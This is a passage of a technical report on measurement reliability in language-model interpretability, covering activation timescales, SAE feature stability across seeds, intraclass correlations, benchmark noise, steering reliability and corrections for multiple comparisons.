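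The same small transformer provides the best evidence that autocorrelation can track real structure. It learned an artificial language in which hidden variables govern blocks of 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. After training, the autocorrelation in the fourth layer fell in steps at the ends of these blocks, including a 13-fold drop between lags 7 and 8. The hidden variables that Cagnetta and Acevedo expected to matter accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation. Autocorrelation that falls in steps has several timescales, and measuring when it crosses a single threshold would capture only one of them.

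### Firing runs and learned decay

The hidden variables in real text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used SAE features and counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active. In Gemma-2-2B, the average run for the 1,000 most active features rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in later ones. A feature that fired on a random 5% of tokens would have an average run of 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05. Shuffling the tokens within each text lowered the averages to between 1.1 and 1.3, so most of the growth with depth reflects word order.

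Run lengths are sensitive to brief gaps. Treating a single inactive token as part of the run raised the averages by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer. Run lengths also don't capture the return of features that switch off and become active again a sentence later.

Across layers, run length correlated with summed autocorrelation at between 0.50 and 0.96, depending on the model, dataset and version of the measures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate. In a more informative ablation test, removing one persistent feature lowered the autocorrelation within its run by 3% to 13%, while removing an active but short-lived feature lowered it by at most 0.7%. Some of this difference may be due to size, because the persistent features were also larger. In Gemma 2 9B, they made up a median 1.2% of the activation's squared norm, compared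 with 0.29% for the short-lived features.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let the SAE learn a decay rate for each feature. The feature's state h is a running average of its activation a:

h_t = λh_{t−1} + (1 − λ)a_t

The coefficient λ lies between 0 and 0.999 and corresponds to a timescale of −1/ln λ tokens. In Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.14 and the 95th percentile about 0.45, which correspond to timescales of about 0.5 and 1.25 tokens. The starting value made little difference, as the final average was 0.162 when every λ started at 0.1 and 0.182 when every λ started at 0.9. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median from 0.122 to 0.151. Larger models had larger values, but even in Pythia-12B the median was 0.338, a timescale of less than one token.

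The information itself lasts far longer. Luo and colleagues also trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M and on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and measured how strongly the residual stream stayed aligned with a feature's direction after the feature fired. The alignment decayed as a power of the lag, with an exponent of about 0.32, so about 14% of the alignment at lag 1 remains at lag 512. An exponential decay with a timescale of 1.25 tokens would be close to zero within a dozen tokens.

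These results are compatible because the SAE receives the model's current activation at every token and can reactivate a feature whenever the information is still there. A learned λ estimates how much carrying a feature forward helps reconstruction, given that the SAE can also reactivate the feature. λ still ranks features sensibly, since features with larger λ stayed aligned for longer.

The alignment measure has the centring problem too. Its baseline is the feature's average over the corpus, so a constant property of a document counts as persistence. As a control, Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different documents, and the exponent rose to about 0.9. This removes both document-level constants and slow changes within documents, so the gap between the exponents doesn't show how much each contributes.

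### Timescales that change along the text

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelation are the same at every position. Reporting a single timescale for a whole text assumes that the series is at least roughly stationary. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared activations with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier and found that the similarity at a given lag differed noticeably between early and late positions.

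For their stationary comparison, Lubana and colleagues replaced all the similarities at each lag with their average. The result is flat by construction, so it doesn't show how much variation chance alone would produce. In a second test, they estimated how many directions the activations at one position effectively occupy across many texts. This number rose steadily along the text, but was nearly constant after they shuffled the positions within each text. This test is more convincing because the shuffled data consists of real activations and so includes sampling noise.

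They also found that the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in an activation. This shows strong dependence on context, but a stationary process can be just as predictable. Part of the figure is also geometric, because 500 random directions would capture about 22% of an activation spread evenly over Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. (Their plots include a baseline for comparison.)

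When activations are non-stationary, a single timescale is an average that depends on which positions the study includes. Suppose a signal has a timescale of 10 tokens in the first half of each document and 50 in the second, with the same variance in both. The pooled autocorrelation crosses 1/e at about lag 23, which matches neither half's timescale. The crossing would move to about 37 if the second half had three times the variance, and to about 10 if the study used only the first half of each document. The quantity being estimated differs in each case, so correcting the estimator's bias would not make the three figures agree.

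Researchers can measure the timescale separately for early, middle and late positions, but this requires shorter stretches, which increase the bias from subtracting a mean. A direction with a true timescale of 25 tokens would appear to have one of about 16 to 18 tokens if researchers subtracted the mean of each 256-token stretch from that stretch. Subtracting an average over documents at each position, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did, avoids most of this bias.

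## Test-retest reliability

A second study of the same attention heads with the same method will give somewhat different numbers, and sometimes a different ranking of the heads. Psychologists have standard formulas for test-retest reliability, the consistency of results across repeated measurements, but interpretability researchers have only recently begun to use them.

### The intraclass correlation

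Suppose a researcher measures the effects of four heads, in logits, and then repeats the study with new prompts.

| Head | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An analysis of variance divides the scatter in the eight measurements into three parts. The variance between heads is 0.0533, the variance between studies is 0.0183, and the remaining error is 0.0067. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between the things measured. It has two common versions:

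agreement = heads / (heads + studies + error) = 0.0533 / 0.0783 = 0.68

consistency = heads / (heads + error) = 0.0533 / 0.0600 = 0.89

Agreement falls when every score shifts by the same amount, but consistency does not change. The claim that head D has an effect of 0.8 logits requires agreement, while the claim that D matters more than A requires only consistency. Papers usually label the two versions ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1), respectively. A third version, ICC(1,1), is for retests in which each head gets its own random conditions. It counts any shift as error and gives 0.64 here. Rules of thumb vary, but under most of them values below 0.4 or 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

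For averages over prompts, the ICC is tied to the standard error:

ICC ≈ V / (V + SE²)

where V is the variance of the true effects between heads. Ten prompts gave a standard error of 0.16 logits in the example at the start of the report. If the heads' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.13, the ICC is 0.0169 / (0.0169 + 0.0256), or 0.40.

The ICC therefore depends on which heads the study includes. If one head in a hundred has a true effect of 2 logits and the other 99 have none, the same standard error gives an ICC of 0.61, even though the ranking of the other 99 reflects only noise.

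### Strong effects that rank poorly

In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. In one large replication project, every attempt to reproduce this effect succeeded. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students this task and six other well-known ones twice, three weeks apart. The ICC of the Stroop effect was only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. On a different task, people responded faster to a large letter than to the small letters it was made of. This effect was about the same size in both sessions, but its ICC was 0.

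A measurement can show an effect in nearly every case and still rank the cases poorly. Experimenters favour tasks on which everyone responds alike, which lowers the intraclass correlation (ICC) because its numerator is the variance between people. The same can happen with attention heads. If their true effects have a mean of 1.0 logit and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the standard error of each measurement is 0.1, every head will show a clear effect, but the ICC will be 0.2.

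Subtracting one score from another often lowers reliability further. In one of Hedge and colleagues' tasks, participants reported the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. The slowdown caused by the distracting arrows had a measurement error of 15 milliseconds, smaller than that of either reaction time used to compute it (24 and 32). But its ICC was 0.40, compared with 0.74 and 0.66 for the reaction times, because the subtraction removed most of the differences between people. A patching effect is also a difference between two scores. The subtraction doesn't affect rankings of heads on the same prompts, since researchers subtract the same unpatched score from every head's patched score. It could affect rankings of prompts or models.

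A low ICC can accompany high agreement. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a language model scored 57 medical interactions twice. Its two ratings of risk were identical 88% of the time, but their ICC was only 0.16, probably because nearly every interaction got the same risk rating, which left almost no differences to measure. Its ratings of whether the advice followed policy were identical 84% of the time and had an ICC of 0.83. Because a lack of variation can lower the ICC, Hedge and colleagues report the standard error of measurement, the square root of the error variance, alongside each ICC.

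### A comparison from brain imaging

Functional MRI (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Many studies compare how strongly a region responds to a task in different people, which makes sense only if the differences are stable. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) combined 90 experiments with about a thousand participants. The average ICC was 0.397 (95% interval 0.330 to 0.460) where researchers had reported all their ICCs, and 0.705 where they had reported only those above some minimum.

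Elliott and colleagues also analysed two newer datasets, in which 65 people repeated a full set of scans after a few months. Across 11 tasks, the ICCs for the main regions of interest ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. These tasks consistently activate the intended regions on average, so the results fit the paradox.

The comparison with interpretability is limited because scanners are noisy and people change over months, while a trained network is not noisy and does not change. But researchers in both fields first asked which parts respond on average, then used the same measurements to rank individual cases.

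### Weakened correlations and the value of repeats

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether features with better explanations also have larger effects on a model's output. Noise in either measurement hides part of the relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.28, or 0.32. Detecting a correlation of 0.6 with 80% power takes about 20 features, and detecting one of 0.32 takes about 75.

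Researchers can also use this attenuation formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. Hedge and colleagues did so for two tests of people's ability to withhold a response, and the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90. They warn that the corrected figure is an estimate. The formula assumes that the two measures have independent errors. If both measures use the same prompts, shared errors can make the observed correlation too high rather than too low.

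Low reliability also weakens comparisons between groups. Several papers had denied this, and *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues against them. If early and late heads truly differ by 0.8 standard deviations, a measure with a reliability of 0.4 will show a difference of about 0.8 × √0.4, or 0.51.

Averaging repeated measurements helps. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of m repeats, each with reliability r:

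reliability of the average = m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

Six repeats raise a reliability of 0.4 to 0.8 (2.4/3.0). In the earlier example, that means 60 prompts instead of 10. Reaching 0.9 would take 14 repeats. The same arithmetic applies to raters. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), judgements of how certain a chatbot sounded had an ICC of 0.33 for one rater and 0.66 for the average of four.

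Repeating a measurement reduces only the errors that vary between repeats. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tracked more than 250 people and found that reliability rose with the number of trials, but that some studies may need several sessions to capture stable traits. In patching studies, new prompt templates serve the same purpose as new sessions.

### What a retest can change

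Rerunning the same code on the same prompts with the same seed tests only the software and should give an ICC of 1. A useful retest changes something, and what it changes determines which claim it tests.

| What changes | What stays the same | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Model and method | The result holds for other prompts of this kind |
| The tool's random seed | Model and data | The result describes the model rather than one run of the tool |
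| The judge that scores explanations | Feature and explanation | The score describes the explanation rather than the judge |
| The model's training seed | Architecture and training data | The result holds for models trained in this way |

The bootstrap comparison of circuits described earlier is a retest with new samples of prompts. High reliability in one row of the table does not imply high reliability in the others. For example, a head's effect could be almost perfectly repeatable across prompts, while the head in the same position does something else in a retrained model.

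ICCs have been published for automated explanation scores, but apparently not for patching effects, attribution scores or probe accuracies. For most other measurements, the evidence consists of overlaps, correlations and standard deviations. None of the studies below retrained a language model with a new seed.

### SAE features across seeds

An ICC requires measuring the same things twice, but a retrained SAE has new features in a new order, so researchers first have to match them to the old ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, so that only their random starting weights differed. They then matched features across each pair to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

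Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both its vectors matched those of the same feature in the other SAE with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

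Many of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its similarity to the feature paired with it in the other SAE was 0.10. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

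*Position*, a 2025 paper, is more optimistic about feature consistency and urges researchers to report it as the average similarity of matched decoder vectors. For Pythia-160M, this average reached about 0.80 with TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features. It was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. A language model also rated the explanations of closely matched features as more alike than those of poorly matched ones (8.3 against 1.7 on a ten-point scale), so vector similarity seems to reflect similarity in meaning.

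The two figures differ partly because 0.80 is an average similarity, while 42% is the share of features above a similarity cutoff. The SAEs in *Position* also had half as many features, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs overlap more. *Position* chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so its 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what a typical SAE has.

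The two papers disagree about architecture. TopK SAEs were among the most consistent in *Position*, but in Paulo and Belrose's tests on GPT-2 they were less consistent than older designs that penalise the total activation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) support Paulo and Belrose in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in another SAE. About 52% of the features had at least a 95% chance of reappearing, and 10% were unstable, with at most a 5% chance. With the older design, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the SAEs reproduced less of the activations' variance (83% against 89%). With longer training, the unstable share in the TopK SAEs fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

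### Different features, same space

Suppose that one SAE has four perpendicular features, and another replaces them with four perpendicular mixtures, each containing all four originals in equal amounts. Every similarity between the two sets is 0.5 in absolute value, so no feature counts as shared. Yet the two sets span exactly the same four-dimensional space, and any activation that one can build from its features, the other can build too. (This assumes that features can have negative strengths, which most SAEs do not allow.)

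Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability is of this kind. They tested whether instability can arise this way using artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80 features outside the plane, but a learned feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The data did not favour one set of directions in the plane strongly enough for every SAE to learn it.

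In GPT-2, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the space they occupied was similar from seed to seed. But that space covered about 60% of the available dimensions, and two random spaces of that size would also overlap heavily. More convincingly, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one SAE did almost as well on another, so the unstable features do seem to lie in similar regions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

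*Position* gives another reason why SAEs trained with different seeds can differ without either being wrong. The researchers trained SAEs with 160 features on data with only 80 true ones. The SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77 because each used its spare features differently.

Features that differ between runs may also matter little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those fire. An SAE they built from the most stable features of many runs was competitive with an ordinary one on standard benchmarks.

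These replies support claims about a space, or about how well an SAE performs a task, but not the claim that one feature is the model's representation of a concept. To support that claim, a researcher needs to show that the feature reappears across runs, or at least give a reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Reappearing is not sufficient, since every run could share the same bias.

### Noise in benchmark scores

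Researchers usually compare the quality of SAEs with SAEBench, a standard set of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran these tests five times on one fixed SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The table shows five of the scores.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
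| Probing with 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, top 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one probe but not others, top 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores that is significant at the 95% level when each SAE is evaluated once. It equals 3.93 times the standard deviation (2.78 × √2, where 2.78 is the usual multiplier for five measurements). On the last test, the SAE's score is barely larger than this difference.

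The thresholds cover only the noise in the evaluation. To include the noise in training, Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. The differences between variants clearly exceeded the noise on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured only how well the SAE reproduced the activations. On at least nine scores, a different variant did best with each of the three seeds. If the winners were random, that would happen 37.5% of the time on any given score. The variants may be about equally good, or the tests may be too noisy to tell them apart.

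Low noise doesn't make a score valid. When the last test in the table used the top 500 features instead of 50, the standard deviation was only 3% of the mean, but the score got worse as SAEs trained for longer.

### Automated explanation scores

To explain thousands of features, researchers show a language model texts that activate each feature and ask for a short description. A second model, the judge, then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) computed ICCs for four ways of scoring these predictions. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it checks whether marked words fit the description. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all fit the description. The samples contained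 roughly 100 to 270 features. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then the result for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
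| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Feature rankings barely agreed when they were computed on different examples from the same collection of texts. All eight values in that row are below the fMRI average of 0.397. Two of the 95% intervals for Apertus-8B lie entirely below zero, so the procedure or the intervals may be flawed. A share of variance can't be negative, and although its estimate can fall below zero when the true share is close to zero, independent draws should not produce an interval that is entirely negative. The low values for the source of the texts are less concerning, because a feature for programming code may rightly score differently on Wikipedia.

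Rewording the description made little difference to most scores, partly because the judge tested every wording on the same texts, so any error from the choice of texts was shared across wordings. The detection tests were also small. Each used ten texts that activated the feature and ten that did not, which gives each feature's score a standard error of about 0.1. With a hundred of each, as Paulo and Belrose used, it would be about 0.03. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a detection reliability of 0.8 would require averaging scores over 19 draws of texts for Pythia-160M and 53 for Apertus-8B.

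These results are compatible with Chanin's, where the automated explanation score varied by only 0.004 between runs, because that score is an average over many features and most of the noise in single features cancels out. This is another example of the reliability paradox, since the average is stable but the ranking of features is not. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between SAE designs are unreliable, because the choice of procedure accounts for more of the variance than the design does. That argument is too strong for noise that is independent between features, which matters mainly when researchers pick out the best features. It is more convincing for choices that shift every score. For example, the average simulation score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the source of the texts, and averaging over more features would not remove that difference.

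*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found a more stable ranking. It scored 49 features on short stored snippets and on natural stretches of text, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. But 44 of the 49 features scored higher on the snippets. That shift would lower a measure of agreement but have little effect on a measure of consistency.

The scores also depended on the judge. On the natural text, the paper's main judge achieved an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations, while a smaller open model achieved 0.19. Both correlations fell to 0.02 or less when the researchers replaced each feature's explanation with another feature's. This suggests that both judges used the explanations, but their scores are not comparable with each other.

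### Steering effects

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to encourage some behaviour, such as agreeing with the user. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often reversed. If the effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, for instance, steering will have the opposite effect on 31% of inputs.

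This kind of unreliability differs from a low ICC, because applying the same vector to the same input again gives the same change in the logits. The differences between inputs may therefore be real and perfectly repeatable, in which case an average effect describes the inputs poorly, however precisely it is measured. To learn whether steering consistently fails on some inputs, researchers would have to rebuild the vector from new examples and check whether the logits move the wrong way on the same inputs. The seven types of prompt could serve as such a retest. Their vectors often pointed in different directions, and none clearly worked best.

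Behaviours seem to rank more consistently by steerability than single inputs do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B towards a range of behaviours. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model. As a possible reason, Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the examples used to build the vector all shifted the activations in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated.

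## Multiple comparisons and selective reporting

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They divided the scanned volume into 8,064 small blocks (voxels) and tested whether the signal in each one differed between the photograph and rest periods. Sixteen voxels passed with a p-value below 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.) After they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

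Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels in a search of that size, and neighbouring voxels tend to pass together, so 16 is not surprising. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging studies from 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. The share was 74% in *NeuroImage* and between 60% and 75% in four other journals, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had made the correction. Many of those who hadn't relied instead on a strict-looking threshold and a minimum cluster size. They cite simulations in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of 10 voxels found clusters in pure noise almost every time.

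### The arithmetic for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them affected some behaviour, and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, about 7 would appear significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.9%. The model's multi-layer perceptrons have 36,864 neurons, so the same search over neurons would give about 1,840 false positives.

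False positives can be common even when some of the effects are real. Suppose 10 of the 144 heads matter and the tests detect all of them. About 7 of the other 134 will also pass, so about 40% of the reported heads will be false positives. If 100 neurons matter and the tests detect them all, about 95% of the reported neurons will be false positives.

### Two kinds of correction

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the threshold becomes 0.05/144, or 0.00035. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below 5%. It also makes real effects harder to detect. A component whose true effect is three standard errors from zero has an 85% chance of passing at the uncorrected 5% level, 28% after correcting for 144 heads, and 3% after correcting for 36,864 neurons.

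The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among those reported. For a target of 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold.
4. Report that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

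Here are invented p-values for ten heads:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | No |

The last "yes" is at rank 4, so the procedure selects four heads, including the third, which missed its own threshold. Without correction, six heads would pass. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005 for every head, only one would pass.

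Step 3 limits the estimated share of findings that are false. If none of the ten heads had an effect, about 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 of them would have p-values of 0.019 or less. The researcher found four, so the estimated false share is at most 0.19/4, or just under 5%. Controlling the FDR limits the average share over repeated studies, and the share in any one list may be higher. When no effect is real, every finding is false, so controlling the FDR also limits the chance of reporting any finding. This is why both corrections left no significant results in the salmon study.

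### Tests that depend on each other

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. But it loses statistical power when tests are correlated. If the 36,864 neurons came in groups of ten identical copies, there would be only about 3,686 distinct tests, and the threshold would be ten times stricter than necessary. For this reason, Bennett and colleagues consider Bonferroni too conservative for most brain scans.

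The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and many forms of positive dependence (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020, *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*). Tests on transformers might violate these conditions. For example, a backup head could have its largest effects on the prompts where the main head has its smallest. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence, but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m for m tests. The divisor is 2.9 for ten tests, 5.6 for 144 and 11.1 for 36,864. In the ten-head example, the Benjamini–Yekutieli version leaves only one finding.

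When tests are dependent, false findings cluster. A study usually measures all its attention heads on the same prompts, so an unusual sample can shift many estimates in the same direction. One study may then have no false findings and the next may have twenty, even if the average number across studies matches the expected number.

Resampling can take these correlations into account. The researcher picks a random half of the prompts, reverses the sign of every head's effect on them, and records the largest standardised mean among the heads. After a thousand repeats, using the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold gives a family-wise error rate of about 5%. Each reversal applies to all heads at once, so it preserves the correlations between them. The method assumes that the effects of an irrelevant head are symmetric around zero. If prompts come from templates, all effects from the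 same template should change sign together.

### The winner's curse

If 144 independent estimates are made of effects that are all truly zero, the largest estimate will be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. With 36,864 such estimates, one per neuron, the largest will be about 4.2 standard errors above zero on average.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on language model rankings, traces the name "winner's curse" to auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the oil. It points out that the bias remains even when every model takes a fresh test exactly once, because sorting the scores selects for favourable noise as well as ability.

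Selecting the largest estimate also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the true effects of 144 heads follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.13 logits, and the standard error is again 0.16. The reliability is then 0.40, as in the previous section. The top head's estimate will average about 0.54 logits above the mean of all heads, but its true effect will average only 0.22 above it. Multiplying the estimated lead by the reliability corrects the exaggeration on average if the true effects roughly follow a bell curve. Attention heads usually don't fit this assumption because a few often matter far more than the rest, so measuring the selected head again on new prompts is safer.

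### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Picking the attention head with the largest effect and reporting that effect on the same prompts is circular analysis, also called double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so they split the neurons by their activity before the treatment. Activity now appears to have risen in the neurons that started low. But some of those neurons started low only by chance, so their activity would have risen without any treatment.

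Correcting for multiple comparisons helps to decide which effects differ from zero, but the estimated sizes of the effects that pass are still inflated. The usual remedy is to select components on one set of data and measure them on another. Bennett and colleagues note that researchers who do this can use a more lenient threshold for selection.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on continuing sequences in which four words appear and then begin to repeat. Huang ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads on 100 examples, picked the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word, and measured those five on another 100 examples. Their average effect was 0.412 nats (units of natural-log probability), with a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.474. Random sets of five heads averaged 0.029 nats, and random sets drawn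 from the same layers as the selected heads averaged 0.051. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect as the selected heads.

The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so noise had little effect on which heads were selected. Huang's evidence that these heads specialise in copying was weaker. If they do, ablating them should do less damage on another task, such as arithmetic. The difference in damage between the tasks was 0.139 nats, with a p-value of 0.078 when compared with random heads. Huang committed in advance to a single larger rerun, in which the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

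Separate data only protects against errors that differ between the two sets. Huang also audited an existing program that was meant to switch off one attention head at a time, but instead altered the attention block's output after the heads had been mixed together. The effects it measured had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and none of its top five heads were in the correct top five. A held-out set would probably not have revealed the bug, because the program makes the same mistake on every prompt. For the same reason, the two sets should use different templates if the claim extends beyond one template.

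When a full search would take too much compute, researchers can narrow it in stages. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant word, ablated only the top 32 on separate prompts, and kept eight. It chose the eight by the lower end of each head's bootstrap interval rather than by the estimate, which makes a noisy head less likely to be selected by chance. On 256 further prompts, the eight heads had a much larger effect than control heads from the same layers. *ObserverBench* chose the controls without using ablation results, matching them to the selected heads on output size and other properties.

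### Choices made after seeing the results

A researcher who can choose among 12 layers, three metrics and two sets of prompts has 72 possible analyses. If these were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 97.5%. In practice the analyses overlap, which lowers this figure. Reporting only the best of several probed layers is one example of the problem, but it can arise even if the researcher doesn't run all 72 analyses. Choosing a layer after looking at a plot, or dropping a set of prompts that "didn't work", has a similar effect. No formula can correct for this, because nobody knows how many analyses the researcher would have considered if the data had looked different.

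Stopping early is another such choice. Testing the data five times as it accumulates and stopping at the first significant result raises a nominal 5% false positive rate to about 14%. Asiaee's intervals, described in the section on patching, remain valid under this kind of monitoring.

The best-known measurement of how much analysts' choices matter comes from brain imaging. The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, which describes the data, explains that the study was done because many researchers suspected that freedom in the analysis was a main cause of false positives. Each team had to answer nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region responded to a particular feature of the task (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse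 analyzes*).

According to figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, the share of teams answering yes ranged from 5.7% to 84.3% across the questions. On two questions, 23 of the 70 teams (32.9%) answered yes, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed about 45% of the time. A team could have found a respectable analysis to support whichever answer it wanted to report.

Other fields have similar results. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested one hypothesis on the same social-science dataset. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Measures of the teams' competence and prior beliefs did not explain the spread. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* found better agreement among analyses of light-based brain imaging. At least 80%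 of the 38 analyses agreed on five of the seven group-level hypotheses.

Mahale's thousands of circuit analyses of GPT-2 small are the closest equivalent in interpretability, although one researcher ran them all. Counted by layer alone, 48% of the circuits pointed to the early layers and 44% to the late ones, so a researcher who favoured either answer could have found support for it. Mahale limited this freedom by fixing the hypotheses, thresholds and exclusion rules and writing an abstract for each possible outcome before the main run. Mahale also logged every departure from the plan, with its date and whether the affected result was already known.

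### Dead salmons in neural networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues define a dead salmon as an explanation that a full analysis returns for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. A network with random weights can serve as such a system. To demonstrate this, they gave 300 film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model. They averaged its activations over the words of each review, reduced each layer's averages to principal components, and tested whether each component correlated with the reviews' sentiment.

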